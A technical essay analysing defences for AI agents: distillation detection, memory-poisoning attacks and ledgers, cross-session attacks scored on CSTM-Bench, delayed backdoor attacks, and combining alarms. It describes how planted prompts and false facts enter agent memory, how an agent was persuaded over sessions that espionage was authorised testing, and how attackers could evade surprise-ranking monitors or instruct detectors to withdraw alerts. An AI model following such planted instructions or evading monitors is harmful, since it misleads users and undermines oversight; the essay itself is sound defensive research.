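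By February 2026, Anthropic had built classifiers for distillation patterns in its traffic and separate tools for detecting coordination across large numbers of accounts. Mixed traffic causes problems for both. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. If 5% of an account's prompts come from a distiller and the rest from ordinary users, the prompts will look varied overall, and the account's active hours will depend mostly on the ordinary users. The model provider would need to find the matching prompts first and then check which accounts sent them. Banning those accounts would also cut off the other customers, some of whom may not know that their reseller is using fraudulent accounts.

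Forwarded requests are even harder to detect. Anthropic says that DeepSeek selected users of coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode and sent their requests to Claude. Because real developers wrote the requests, this traffic would contain the same system prompts, startup files and varied tasks as legitimate coding sessions. It might still be detectable from the links between accounts.

Even those links may be missing if the company that trains the model never contacts the service. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had collected them through outside applications and routing services, whose users may have been honest customers sending ordinary prompts. Session monitoring can't detect that someone will later sell a copy of the conversation.

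## Unexplained changes in stored memory

Persistent memory can change between sessions, when there is no conversation to monitor. To detect such a change, an operator needs to know what the memory should contain at the start of the next session and compare that with its actual contents.

### Replaying the logged writes

A memory ledger is an ordered log of every write to memory. The operator takes a copy of the last state it has checked and applies each later write to it:

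expected memory = last checked memory, with all later logged writes applied in order

Any difference between the expected memory and the memory available to the next session is unexplained. An entry may have different text, an entry may appear or disappear without a logged write, or a logged write may not have taken effect.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent ends Monday's session with three entries in memory. That evening, the bookkeeper raises an approval limit on the settings page, and the harness logs the edit. Overnight, somebody edits the memory file directly and changes the supplier's bank account details.

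| Entry | End of Monday's session | Logged write | Expected on Tuesday | Found on Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's account | ends in 4471 | none | ends in 4471 | ends in 9026 | unexplained |
| Approval limit | 1,000 euros | bookkeeper, 18:05: 1,500 euros | 1,500 euros | 1,500 euros | explained |
| Answer style | short | none | short | short | unchanged |

If the operator only compared Monday's hashes with Tuesday's, both the account and the limit would raise an alert, whereas replaying the log raises one only for the account.

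The log has to contain the text that each write produced, or a hash of it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes the memory after a session as a function of the earlier memory and the session. That function may include extracting facts and merging entries. A language model often does this work and may choose different words the second time, so an operator can't check an entry such as "merged notes 4 and 7" by repeating the merge. The log should also be stored where the agent and its tools can't write to it. Otherwise, someone who edits the memory could add a matching log entry.

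Replaying the logged writes does not detect poisoned memory that arrives through the normal channel. If a forged e-mail contains a false account number and the agent saves it as a useful fact, the harness logs an ordinary write. The expected memory then matches the actual memory, so the comparison shows no unexplained change.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent writes to long-term memory. The agent can follow an explicit instruction to remember something, apply a standing policy about what to save, summarise a long conversation, or turn a completed task into a reusable skill. An attacker's text can enter memory by any of these routes, and a complete ledger would record a normal write each time. The study excludes attackers who can edit the memory directly, who are the only attackers that replay can catch.

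### Harmless changes that look like tampering

Many memory systems routinely rewrite old entries. After a session, they may merge two entries, reword one, or replace several with a summary. Yang and colleagues tested five systems, which store memory as linked notes (A-MEM), a graph of relations (Graphiti), a hierarchy (Letta), a list of extracted facts (Mem0), and linked facts and episodes (Memora).

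A simple integrity check would flag unexplained changes in stored memory. Kiteworks' *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that uses hashes to check that memory hasn't changed since it was first written. The tool also flags unusually large writes and can restore the memory to an earlier state.

Expiry causes a similar problem. If the harness removes an expired entry without logging the removal, it looks as if somebody had deleted it.

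The log record of an edit made on another device may arrive late. If a user corrects a note on a phone and the note arrives before its log record, a comparison of stored memory with the log shows an unexplained change until the record arrives. The operator can avoid a false alert by waiting for all devices to synchronise before comparing, but an agent might use a tampered entry in the meantime.

A software update can change every entry at once, for example by storing dates in a new format. The operator then has to convert the expected memory to the new format before comparing it with the stored memory.

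Unlike the statistical false alarms from token counts, each of these false alarms points to a program that changes memory without logging it. Fixing that program stops all later alarms of the same type. Merging and expiry should therefore cause few false alarms once the harness logs them properly, but manual edits will remain a problem.

### Links that plant recommendations

Companies have already tried to plant entries in assistants' memory to promote their products. Microsoft (2026) reported that the links behind some "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites contain a hidden prompt instructing the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

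Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that tried to add an entry to an AI assistant's memory. AI Productivity's *Microsoft Finds 31 Companies Secretly Poisoning AI Chatbot Memories* gives the observation period as 60 days. These counts cover attempts and don't measure how many people clicked or how often an assistant saved the entry. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* reports that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies the practice as memory poisoning.

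Criminal use seems to be less common. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers weren't yet using memory poisoning broadly as of November 2026, and that most demonstrations came from security researchers. Those demonstrations have involved widely used products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

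Kasabji's view is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" doesn't include companies that promote themselves. Operators also have to decide whether to count such companies as attackers. An operator that counts planted recommendations as poisoning will measure a higher prevalence, and therefore a higher precision with the same detector, than one that looks only for fraud.

The planted links also make it harder to trace where a memory came from, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message. A harness that records only the sender would attribute the resulting memory to the user. To avoid this, it would also need to record that a link had filled in the text.

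### Strong and weak signals

The planted prompts are fairly easy to recognise because they include an instruction to remember something. Dash and colleagues call an attack "strong-signal" if its text contains a recognisable pattern like this, such as a command to save something or a condition that triggers a write. A weak-signal attack has no such pattern. In one of their examples, a document lists a false website as the normal place to re-enter Wi-Fi credentials, and the agent saves this because it looks like a network policy.

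They tested 3,240 attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. After each task, a language model judged whether the attacker's instruction was now in memory:

| Attack | Signal | Saved by OpenClaw | Saved by Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | strong | 18% | 43% |
| Instruction that takes effect when the user agrees to something | strong | 68% | 76% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | strong | 45% | 85% |
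| False fact presented as a policy or preference | weak | 8% | 65% |
| Invented record of a successful task | weak | 32% | 73% |
| Harmful step in a task that becomes a skill | weak | not applicable | 58% |

In a later session, the saved entry affected the agent's behaviour in 17% of cases with OpenClaw and 65% with Hermes, averaged over the types of attack. About 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes worked from start to finish, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results.

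Hermes saves information more freely than OpenClaw and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. An operator could therefore reduce the danger by changing how the agent saves and loads memories, even without detecting attacks.

The results come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. For e-mails, Slack messages and web pages, the researchers also gave the agent the text in a labelled block and told it to treat the text as untrusted, so the rates may differ in real use.

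Dash and colleagues then ran four prompt-injection defences on the attacks and on harmless examples. The last row shows one of them after retraining on memory poisoning:

| Defence | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |
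| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 47% | 5.3% |

PromptArmor, which uses a model with 70 billion parameters, did best overall but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. If one text in 10,000 were an attack, only about one in 150 of its alerts would be correct. When used as an alarm, DataFilter flagged harmless examples more than twice as often as attacks.

Retraining made PIGuard much better at finding weak signals, but it also raised the false-positive rate about sixteenfold. The original rate of 0.3% is uncertain. All the published false-positive rates are multiples of a third of a percent, which suggests that the tests used about 300 harmless examples, although the benchmark contains 2,997. If so, the 0.3% comes from a single false alarm, and the true rate could be nearly 2%.

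### A plain false fact

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the simplest weak-signal attack, a false statement with no instruction or suspicious wording. In one example, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, and the poisoned memory is a short exchange in which the user asks how many there are and the assistant answers 15. The exchange looks like any other stored conversation.

The test used Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, and LongMemEval, a set of questions about facts from long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model generated a false answer and three short exchanges that repeated it. These 360 exchanges made up about 1.2% of the stored text and reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%.

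Aegis screens each memory before saving it, and it accepted all 360. The same screen detected 83% of the attacks in a standard collection of injected instructions, so it is not generally weak. It also flagged 3.5% of harmless texts that contain suspicious words. The paper's summary reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% alongside the 83%, but according to the detailed results, that rate comes from a version without the final language-model stage, and that version detected 62% of the attacks.

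While loading the ordinary chat histories, the screen also rejected 109 of 124,462 exchanges because they contained text that resembled passwords. These false alarms were the only alarms it raised in the memory tests.

Karunanidhi argues that no screen can recognise a false fact from its text alone, since it would have to know the right answer. Aegis has a second defence, which ranks memories by source when the agent searches for them. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is:

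score = similarity weight × similarity to the question + trust weight × trust in the source

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for text from an untrusted channel, such as a web page. The false memories repeated the wording of the questions, which made their similarity 0.32 higher than that of the genuine ones. Suppose a genuine memory has a similarity of 0.50 and a false one 0.82:

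| Similarity weight | Trust weight | Score of genuine memory | Score of false memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (default) | 0.15 (default) | 0.405 | 0.492 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.470 | 0.369 |

With the default weights, the false memory ranks first. An untrusted memory ranks above a trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 times the ratio of the trust weight to the similarity weight. This threshold is 0.175 with the default weights and 0.544 with the others.

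The test results matched this arithmetic. Accuracy was 30% without any ranking by source and 31.7% with the default weights, a difference that was not statistically significant. It rose to 47.5% with the heavier trust weight.

But the heavier weight also hid genuine information. In another test, with no poisoned memories, Karunanidhi labelled the memories that contained the answers as untrusted. Accuracy dropped from 85.8% to 4.2% because none of these memories appeared in the search results for any question. A company whose agent learns supplier details from incoming e-mails could lose access to all those details this way.

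The heavier weight may even remove more harmless untrusted text from the search results than false memories. The false memories still took up 8.8% of the results in the main test. When Karunanidhi added harmless untrusted text in a third test, its share fell from 6.6% to zero. The tests used different data, but a likely reason for the difference is that only the false memories imitated the questions. Accuracy in the third test rose from 31.7% to 70%, partly because no answer required the harmless untrusted text.

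Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of search results that can come from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested this. The limit would have to be low. Each search returned 15 memories, three of them poisoned, so a limit of three would have let all the poisoned ones through.

The attacker in these tests knew the questions in advance but did not try to refine the false memories, so a more determined attacker could do more damage. Karunanidhi had little reason to exaggerate the failures of a product from the same company, but the results cover only one memory system.

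### Forcepoint's risk score and contradiction check

In the playlist example, the memory contained both 20 and 15. A program that compared new entries with old ones could have detected the conflict without determining which number was right.

The security company Forcepoint proposes such a comparison as part of a scheme in which an agent treats every memory as untrusted before saving or retrieving it. According to Red Sky Alliance's *MINJA*, the scheme stores each memory with its source, the type of source, whether the user has confirmed it, and a risk score. The score rises if the memory contains phrases meant to shape later behaviour, such as "from now on", or if an unfamiliar website, contact or supplier suddenly appears. The software holds back any new memory that contradicts an existing one.

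IT Pro describes the scoring as heuristic, meaning that it relies on rules of thumb. It is a vendor's proposal, and its usefulness depends on how often the rules flag ordinary memories. The table applies them to examples from this section:

| New memory | Phrase rule | Unfamiliar name rule | Contradiction check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Remember this company as a trusted source" | flags it | flags it if the company is new | no conflict |
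| False website for Wi-Fi credentials | misses it | flags it | flags it if the real procedure is in memory |
| 15 playlists instead of 20 | misses it | misses it | flags it if the 20 is in memory |
| User's honest request to answer in German from now on | flags it | no reason to flag it | flags it if another language is in memory |
| Supplier's genuine new bank account | no reason to flag it | no reason to flag it | flags it |

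The contradiction check covers the case that Aegis missed, but even a perfect check would also flag ordinary updates. Facts about people and companies change often, and in LongMemEval, 78 of the 500 questions are about information that the user has updated.

The check also keeps whichever version arrived first. If an attacker's account number is already in memory, the software will hold back the bookkeeper's correction. Even when the old entry is genuine, the agent might pay a supplier's closed account while the new number waits for review. The agent should therefore ask the bookkeeper which number is right before it pays. Kasabji similarly recommends that a person approve payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

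### SafeHarness

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a memory ledger with alarms that work during a session. The system, SafeHarness, never overwrites a memory entry. It adds a new one and records the type of source, the agent that wrote it, the time and a hash of the content, so an operator can reconstruct earlier states.

After each write, the system records a violation if the text stored under an existing key has changed, or if the share of writes from outside the system exceeds a limit. It also records violations for blocked tool calls and suspected prompt injections. It then calculates the violation rate over the last 20 actions:

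violation rate = actions with a violation / actions in the window

If the rate exceeds 0.3, a language model has to check every later tool call, including those that would normally need only a quick check against fixed rules.

With 20 actions in the window, it takes seven violations to exceed the limit. Early in a session, the window contains fewer actions, so one violation among the first three is enough. This seems to have happened in the tests, since one published example shows a rate of 0.33, which 20 actions can't produce. The simplest agent in the tests took at most five steps per task, so its results are weak evidence of how the window works in long sessions.

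Both memory alarms would also respond to ordinary use. For example, the bookkeeper's new approval limit changes the text under an existing key. In a personal assistant, most memories may come from the user and from tools, so the share of outside writes could always be high. One legitimate edit late in a session has little effect, but several at the start could subject the rest of the session to the slower checks.

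The tests don't include an altered memory store. In what Lin and colleagues call a memory attack, the test software put four invented turns at the start of the conversation, in which the user appeared to authorise dangerous operations. This is the forged history that authentication codes can expose. The table shows the results for 200 tasks with the model DeepSeek-Chat:

| Agent | Attack success without defence | With a safety policy in the prompt | With SafeHarness | Actions SafeHarness blocked without an attack | Actions it blocked during the attack |
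|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 55.5% | 39.5% | 36.0% | 174 | 157 |
| Agent with a critic | 32.0% | 23.0% | 19.5% | 118 | 62 |
| Agent that learns skills | 70.0% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 212 | 238 |

SafeHarness reduced successful attacks with all three agents, but for two of them a written safety policy worked almost as well. Averaged over the three agents and two modes of the model, SafeHarness reduced the success of forged histories by about 31%, compared with 42% across all five types of attack.

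The number of blocked actions was a poor sign of an attack. With two of the three agents, SafeHarness blocked fewer actions during the attack than without it. Blocks made without an attack aren't necessarily false alarms, because the benchmark contains many requests that an agent should refuse. Lin and colleagues report no separate false-positive rate for the memory alarms, so an operator can't estimate how many legitimate edits would trigger them.

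SafeHarness also saves a copy of the agent's files and memory every three steps and restores the latest copy after a confirmed attack. This removes a poisoned entry only if the copy is older than the entry. If the entry was written in an earlier session, every copy from the current session would contain it.

Deleting the original entry may not be enough either, because an agent that reads it can write the same claim into new entries. Yang and colleagues tracked this by comparing the memory before and after the poisoned session and following the entries through later sessions. With A-MEM, in about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned content, at least some of it came from entries written or changed after the original.

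A ledger could help trace these copies if each write listed the memories the agent had read beforehand. For an agent like Hermes, which loads its memory at the start of every session, that list would connect the poisoned entry to everything the agent saved in later sessions. The operator would have to review all those entries, or restore the memory from before the poisoned write and lose the legitimate changes made since.

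## Attacks spread over many sessions

A memory ledger links sessions through the entries an agent has stored. An attacker can also spread an attack over several sessions without touching stored memory, by making requests that are each harmless on their own.

Suppose somebody uses a colleague's account to ask the bookkeeper's agent four questions, each on a different day: which suppliers send an invoice every month, what amount needs a second approval, what day payments go out, and when the finance manager is on holiday. A new employee might ask any one of these. With all four answers, a fraudster can work out when a false invoice is likely to get through.

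A detector that keeps no memory between sessions can use only the current one. If an honest employee could have had the same session as an attacker, the detector has to treat the two sessions alike. Flagging both raises false alarms about ordinary questions, and passing both misses the attack. A better model doesn't solve this, because the text it receives doesn't contain the evidence needed to tell them apart.

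Linking the sessions adds that evidence. If 5% of employees ask each of four questions in a given month, and the questions are independent, only one employee in 160,000 asks all four. But real questions are seldom independent, and an auditor would have good reason to ask all of them.

The parts of an attack spread over many sessions have to be combined somewhere. According to *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), this may happen in the agent's memory, in a shared file or database, in the mind of a human reviewer who reads several tickets, or in the attacker's own notes. The paper's main real-world example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. An agent carried out roughly 80–90% of the intrusion after the attackers had convinced it, over many sessions, that it was doing authorised security testing. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long attacks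 on agents, found that defences designed for single turns didn't reliably stop them.

### How CSTM-Bench defines an attack

Azarafrooz's own benchmark, CSTM-Bench, came out in April 2026 and covers 26 types of attack. It classifies them by the stages they go through, such as exploring a system, gaining access, gaining more permissions and carrying out the harmful act. It also classifies them by how their parts combine:

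| Operation | How the parts form an attack |
|---|---|
| Accumulate | each session goes a little further than the last |
| Compose | pieces that look unrelated cause harm only together |
| Launder | a harmless-looking step, such as a summary, hides where sensitive information came from |
| Inject on reader | separate messages form an instruction to the detector once it reads them in one log |

An attack can use several of these operations. The last one affects only detectors that link sessions, so linking sessions also creates a new way to attack the monitor.

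Whether a request is a violation depends on the agent's job, so each scenario includes one of seven short policy statements. For example, the support agent may answer questions about products, orders and accounts, but must never reveal internal systems, run code or share credentials. A request to deploy new software would violate that policy but could be routine for the benchmark's server-management agent.

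The benchmark has 54 scenarios, each a series of sessions. Of the scenarios, 26 contain an attack, 14 contain ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack. In the last group, a user may make one more request after a long run of approvals, or split an instruction between two agents. An attack scenario averages about 26 messages, nearly always one per session. About four of the messages contain part of the attack, surrounded by harmless text.

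Azarafrooz published two versions, or splits, of these scenarios. In the first, called "dilution", every attack scenario has at least one session that looks suspicious by itself. For the second, called "cross-session", Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the sessions that a detector had flagged. It kept details such as file paths and web addresses but made the requests sound authorised. It had up to six attempts per session and disguised 90 of the 113.

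In 12 of the 26 attack scenarios, no single session then set off the detector. Some passages in the paper say that the rewriter cleared 14 scenarios, but the results show that 14 is the number the detector still caught. The detector was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a short prompt, and another model or a person might still notice something in a session from those 12 scenarios.

### Three ways to read the same sessions

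All three detectors in the test use Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all three know the agent's policy:

- The per-session judge reads each session separately and flags the scenario if any session seems to break the policy.
- The full-log reader gets every message in chronological order in one prompt and gives a single verdict.
- The bounded-memory reader gets only the messages that other software has selected, up to a maximum of 50.

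The selection for the bounded memory works as follows:

1. Before the test, a language model writes example sentences that comply with the agent's policy, and another model converts them into lists of numbers, as in Nautilus Compass.
2. The software fits a Gaussian distribution to these lists and sets a threshold that 90% of the compliant examples stay below.
3. It measures how far each new message lies from the distribution. This distance is the message's "surprise".
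4. It stores the message if its surprise exceeds the threshold. The excess becomes the message's weight.
5. If there are more than 50 entries, it merges two similar ones, adds their weights and shows only the text of the heavier one.
6. It sorts the entries by weight and passes their text to Claude.

The table gives the results. The false alarms are the same on both splits because the rewriter didn't change the harmless scenarios.

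| Detector | Attacks found, dilution split | Attacks found, cross-session split | Ordinary scenarios flagged | Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Bounded-memory reader | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

A harmless scenario has about 17 sessions on average, and the per-session judge could wrongly flag any of them. An independent error rate of 1.4% per session would therefore be enough to flag three of the 14 ordinary scenarios.

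The bounded-memory reader did best overall, but attacks make up 48% of the benchmark. If only one linked history in 1,000 contained an attack, the reader's precision would be about 0.7%, assuming it kept its 73% detection rate from the cross-session split and its false-positive rate of 3 in 28. The false-positive rate might be lower in traffic with fewer attack-like cases, but 14 ordinary scenarios are too few to establish that. Even if none of them produced a false alarm, the true rate could be around 20%.

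### What dilution does to the full-log reader

The full-log reader received every clue but missed three attacks on the first split. In one, many harmless questions together revealed sensitive information. In another, a few attack messages were hidden among many ordinary ones. The third involved unspoken cooperation between agents. The longest prompt filled only 14.8% of the model's context window, so the logs weren't too long for it.

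Azarafrooz attributes these misses to dilution, meaning that the model judges the whole log to be routine because most of it is routine work. The second split shows this more clearly. In six scenarios, the per-session judge flagged at least one session, but the same model found nothing wrong when it read the full log.

The full-log reader did find five of the 12 attacks that no single session revealed, probably because the same tool calls, user identifiers or file details appeared in several sessions. Together, the full-log reader and the per-session judge found 19 attacks, as many as the bounded-memory reader found alone.

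Azarafrooz didn't test the same attack with different amounts of harmless text, so the results don't isolate the effect of dilution. The full-log reader may flag less often regardless of dilution. It raised seven false alarms in the 28 harmless scenarios, compared with 12 for the per-session judge. The per-session judge also had about 24 chances to flag each attack scenario, while the full-log reader had one.

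It is also unclear why the bounded memory helped. The limit of 50 entries can't be the reason, because no attack scenario has more than 40 messages and the software never had to merge any. The improvement must come from leaving out unsurprising messages, from sorting the others by weight, or from the different instructions Claude received with this input. Azarafrooz lists the effect of those instructions as an open question.

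On the second split, the bounded-memory reader found seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that the full-log reader found. If the two were equally good, a result at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. This suggests, but does not establish, that the bounded-memory reader is better, and the paper describes all its numbers as directional.

The attacker in the test also never tried to evade the surprise ranking. Its rewriter received criticism from a different detector, the per-session judge. An attacker who knew about the ranking could make each message sound like the agent's normal work so that the software wouldn't store it.

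The results also do not show that the detectors would stop an attack in time. The paper's main measure is supposed to count only attacks caught before their final harmful step. But the full-log and bounded-memory readers classified each scenario as a whole, and the scoring software marked every part of a flagged attack as detected. The paper also gives three different counts (6, 16 and 19) of the attack types with a marked final step.

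Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, which sells security products. The benchmark's conversations are synthetic, and Azarafrooz withheld the results of a commercial ranking system evaluated on the same test. Anyone can download the scenarios and try another detector on them, but Azarafrooz didn't release the code for the evaluation or the bounded memory.

### The cost of reading everything

The full-log prompts totaled 2.77 million tokens, or about 51,000 per scenario. The paper gives no count for the per-session judge. That judge reads each session once but has to read its instructions again with each one, so its total is probably similar.

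The paper lists 49,062 tokens for a step in the bounded-memory process across all 54 scenarios, or about 900 per scenario. An average message has roughly 1,900 tokens, so this figure can't include the text of even one average message per scenario, and the true number must be higher.

The difference in tokens read is larger when a detector runs after every session. With 25 sessions of 1,900 tokens each, reading the log once at the end takes 47,500 tokens, while rereading it after each session takes 617,500. After 1,000 sessions, the log would have 1.9 million tokens and no longer fit in Claude Sonnet 4.6's one-million-token window. The operator would probably drop the oldest sessions, where a slow attack begins. A memory of 50 average messages would stay at about 95,000 tokens per reading.

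The bounded memory loses some of this saving because it benefits less from the discount that many providers give when a prompt repeats the beginning of an earlier one. A log grows only at the end, so nearly all of it qualifies. The bounded memory is sorted by weight, so a surprising new message can move everything below it. In the test, an average of 44% of the list, counting from the top, stayed the same from one reading to the next.

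CSTM-Bench's overall score gives this stability a weight of 30%, and the full-log reader automatically gets the maximum stability score. On the first split, the full-log reader therefore scores 0.868 overall, compared with 0.775 for the bounded-memory reader, even though it finds fewer attacks and raises more false alarms. Azarafrooz says the two overall scores aren't comparable. The maximum is reasonable as a measure of stability, but it doesn't account for the log's length.

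### A harmless customer with monitoring output

An ordinary first turn can look strange. In one session that the benchmark labels harmless, a support chat message begins with an instruction to work out which part is the customer's question and which parts are copied material. The customer then pastes monitoring output from a software deployment pipeline and explains that they are fixing a technical problem while doing some personal shopping.

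A check on first-turn structure would probably flag the message, because it contains instructions and machine output from somewhere else along with the customer's question. The surprise ranking would probably store it too, since it has little in common with sentences about orders and accounts. At 2,744 characters, or about 700 tokens, the message is well below the limits in the Splunk and Elastic rules.

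In a later session of the same scenario, the attacker also poses as a customer and pastes technical text, in this case program code with a question about usage limits. A rule against technical material in support chats would treat both sessions alike. The policy statement is more useful because it prohibits the agent from revealing the shop's internal systems but does not prohibit customers from showing their own. A monitor can apply it only if it can identify whose monitoring output appears in the chat.

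An alarm about this session wouldn't count as an error, because the session belongs to an attack scenario and the per-session judge gets credit for a scenario if it flags any session in it. The judge flagged 113 sessions in the attack scenarios, which contain only 109 messages marked as parts of an attack, so at least four flagged sessions contain no such message. Some may be "cover-up" sessions, in which the attacker tells the detector afterwards to withdraw its alert, but others may be as harmless as this one.

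Real customers probably paste monitoring output into a shop's chat less often than this synthetic customer does. The software that padded the messages was supposed to match the added text to each agent's job, because code in a support chat would cause false alarms.

### Attacks with delayed effects

A University of Calgary study looked at delay, which also makes single checks unreliable. Its two researchers examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with persistent memory and followed each agent's behaviour over a series of steps. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. One of the researchers describes the study in an article republished by Stuff.

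Two types of attack could escape evaluations that examine one step at a time. Slow-drift attacks change the agent's behaviour gradually, and backdoor attacks stay inactive until a trigger appears. In both cases, the agent could behave normally for much of the interaction, so a tester who checks it right after it reads the malicious text might conclude that the attack has failed.

Some attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they developed. A monitor that clears earlier warnings after a few quiet sessions could discard its best evidence, and one that alerts only when risk rises steadily could miss the attack. Eight of CSTM-Bench's 26 attack types escalate gradually by design, so a detector tuned on those might do worse on attacks whose apparent risk rises and falls.

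The researcher's article gives no detection rates, so it is evidence that the problem exists but doesn't indicate its size. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) says the study appeared in *IEEE Access* and points out that simulated attacks can't show how common real ones are. It also describes a test by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which hidden instructions altered the session summaries of an Amazon Bedrock agent and so reached later sessions.

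Delay also weakens checks on what an agent saves to memory. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) found that such checks accept records that look harmless but cause harm later, when the agent retrieves them together or meets a trigger. To catch them, an operator would need to examine the retrieved memories together when the agent uses them.

### Identity, retention and privacy

CSTM-Bench supplies each scenario's sessions already grouped, so it doesn't test whether an operator could have linked them. In practice, an operator has to choose what to link sessions by. An account identifier works when each person has one account, but it can't link the sessions of ten employees whose agents all retrieved the same malicious document. To link those, the operator would also need to record the source of retrieved text.

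Changing accounts splits an attack into smaller pieces. Suppose a detector needs to see three of an attack's four parts in one history. If the parts are split at random between two accounts, one account will hold at least three of them 62.5% of the time. The detector never catches an attacker who deliberately puts two parts in each account. Shared payment methods and similar links, like those in Anthropic's distillation cases, could reconnect the accounts, but they also connect honest people.

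Shared accounts cause the opposite error. In the earlier example, one employee in 160,000 would ask all four questions in a month. If 20 employees use the same account, and each has a 5% chance of asking each question, the chance that all four appear in the account's history is about 17%. A company that sends all its staff's requests through one service account would look much the same to the model provider. The company could pass on a separate identifier for each user, but that would give the provider more information about its employees.

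How long an operator keeps its logs limits how slow an attack it can detect. If an attacker sends one part every two weeks, the fourth arrives 42 days after the first, so a 30-day log never contains more than three. A 90-day log would contain all four, along with three times as many conversations from honest users. Any of these conversations could leak, and more staff may be able to read them.

A bounded memory stores far less text, but the messages it keeps are those that differ most from the agent's normal work. In a shop's support chat, these might include a customer's account of an illness or a divorce. Deleting a message later can also be difficult, because in Azarafrooz's design one merged entry can contain up to five messages and its weight depends on all of them. If a customer asks the operator to delete one, removing the text would leave its influence on the weight.

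An operator could store labels such as "asked about approval limits" instead of the text. Four labels would be enough to detect the questions in the example, and they reveal less than the conversations. But someone has to choose the labels in advance, so a new kind of attack may not match any of them. A later detector also can't correct a wrong label, because the text wasn't stored.

The operator could also replace each user's name with a keyed code, like those for conversation turns. Each user would keep the same code, so their sessions would stay linked without showing who they are. Changing the key every month would limit how long anyone could follow a user, but it would also break the link between sessions of the same attack that fall in different months.

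## Combining weak signals into one session score

A session may set off several of the alarms described so far, such as those for an unusually large startup context and an unexplained change in memory. Each alarm is weak evidence by itself because most sessions that set it off are harmless. The strength of the combined evidence depends on how often each alarm goes off in attacks and in harmless sessions, and on whether the alarms share causes.

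### Multiplying the odds

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. An alarm that goes off in 60% of attacks and 5% of harmless sessions has a likelihood ratio of 12. Multiplying the odds of an attack before the alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it. If two alarms are independent, the operator can multiply by both ratios:

odds after = odds before × (d₁ / f₁) × (d₂ / f₂)

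At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the odds that a session is an attack start at 1 to 9,999. Two such alarms multiply those odds by 144, giving 144 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1.4%. In a million sessions with 100 attacks, both alarms go off in 36 attacks and about 2,500 harmless sessions.

Alerting only when both alarms go off makes precision twelve times as high as with one alarm, but the operator misses 64 attacks instead of 40. Alerting when either alarm goes off catches 84 attacks and wrongly flags about 97,500 sessions. The likelihood ratio of that rule is 8.6, lower than that of one alarm.

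An alarm that stays silent is evidence that a session is harmless. These alarms stay silent in 40% of attacks and 95% of harmless sessions, so each silent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.42. If one alarm goes off and the other doesn't, the odds rise about fivefold, compared with twelvefold if only the first alarm is counted.

Many scoring systems add points instead of multiplying odds. The two methods give the same result if each signal's points are proportional to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Splunk's 20 risk points for a large prompt would also have to meet this condition.

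### One release, four alarms

Multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence when one harmless event sets off several alarms. For example, a new release of the harness can enlarge the startup context, add text before the first message, give every session the same frame and rewrite the memory files, which sets off the alarms for size, first-turn structure, templates and memory all at once.

Suppose each of the four has the rates used above, and 1% of harmless sessions take place just after a release, before the operator has updated the baselines. Those sessions set off all four alarms. The remaining false alarms, and the alarms in attacks, are independent. The table compares rules that require one to four particular alarms:

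| Alarms required | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with releases | Chance of an attack if independent | Chance with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 144 | 31 | 1.4% | 0.31% |
| 3 | 1,728 | 21 | 15% | 0.21% |
| 4 | 20,736 | 13 | 67% | 0.13% |

Here, a session with four alarms is about as likely to be an attack as a session with one, although an analyst who trusts the multiplication would think it was probably an attack. Requiring a third or fourth alarm makes the rule worse because it discards more attacks but hardly any of the sessions affected by a release.

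The operator can remove this cause by matching changes to approved releases, as with startup files, and updating all four baselines at once. For causes that nobody has thought of, it can count how often harmless sessions set off all four alarms together. If the alarms were independent, they would coincide in one harmless session in 160,000, and confirming a rate that low would take about 480,000 harmless sessions with no coincidences. The sample would also have to include some release days.

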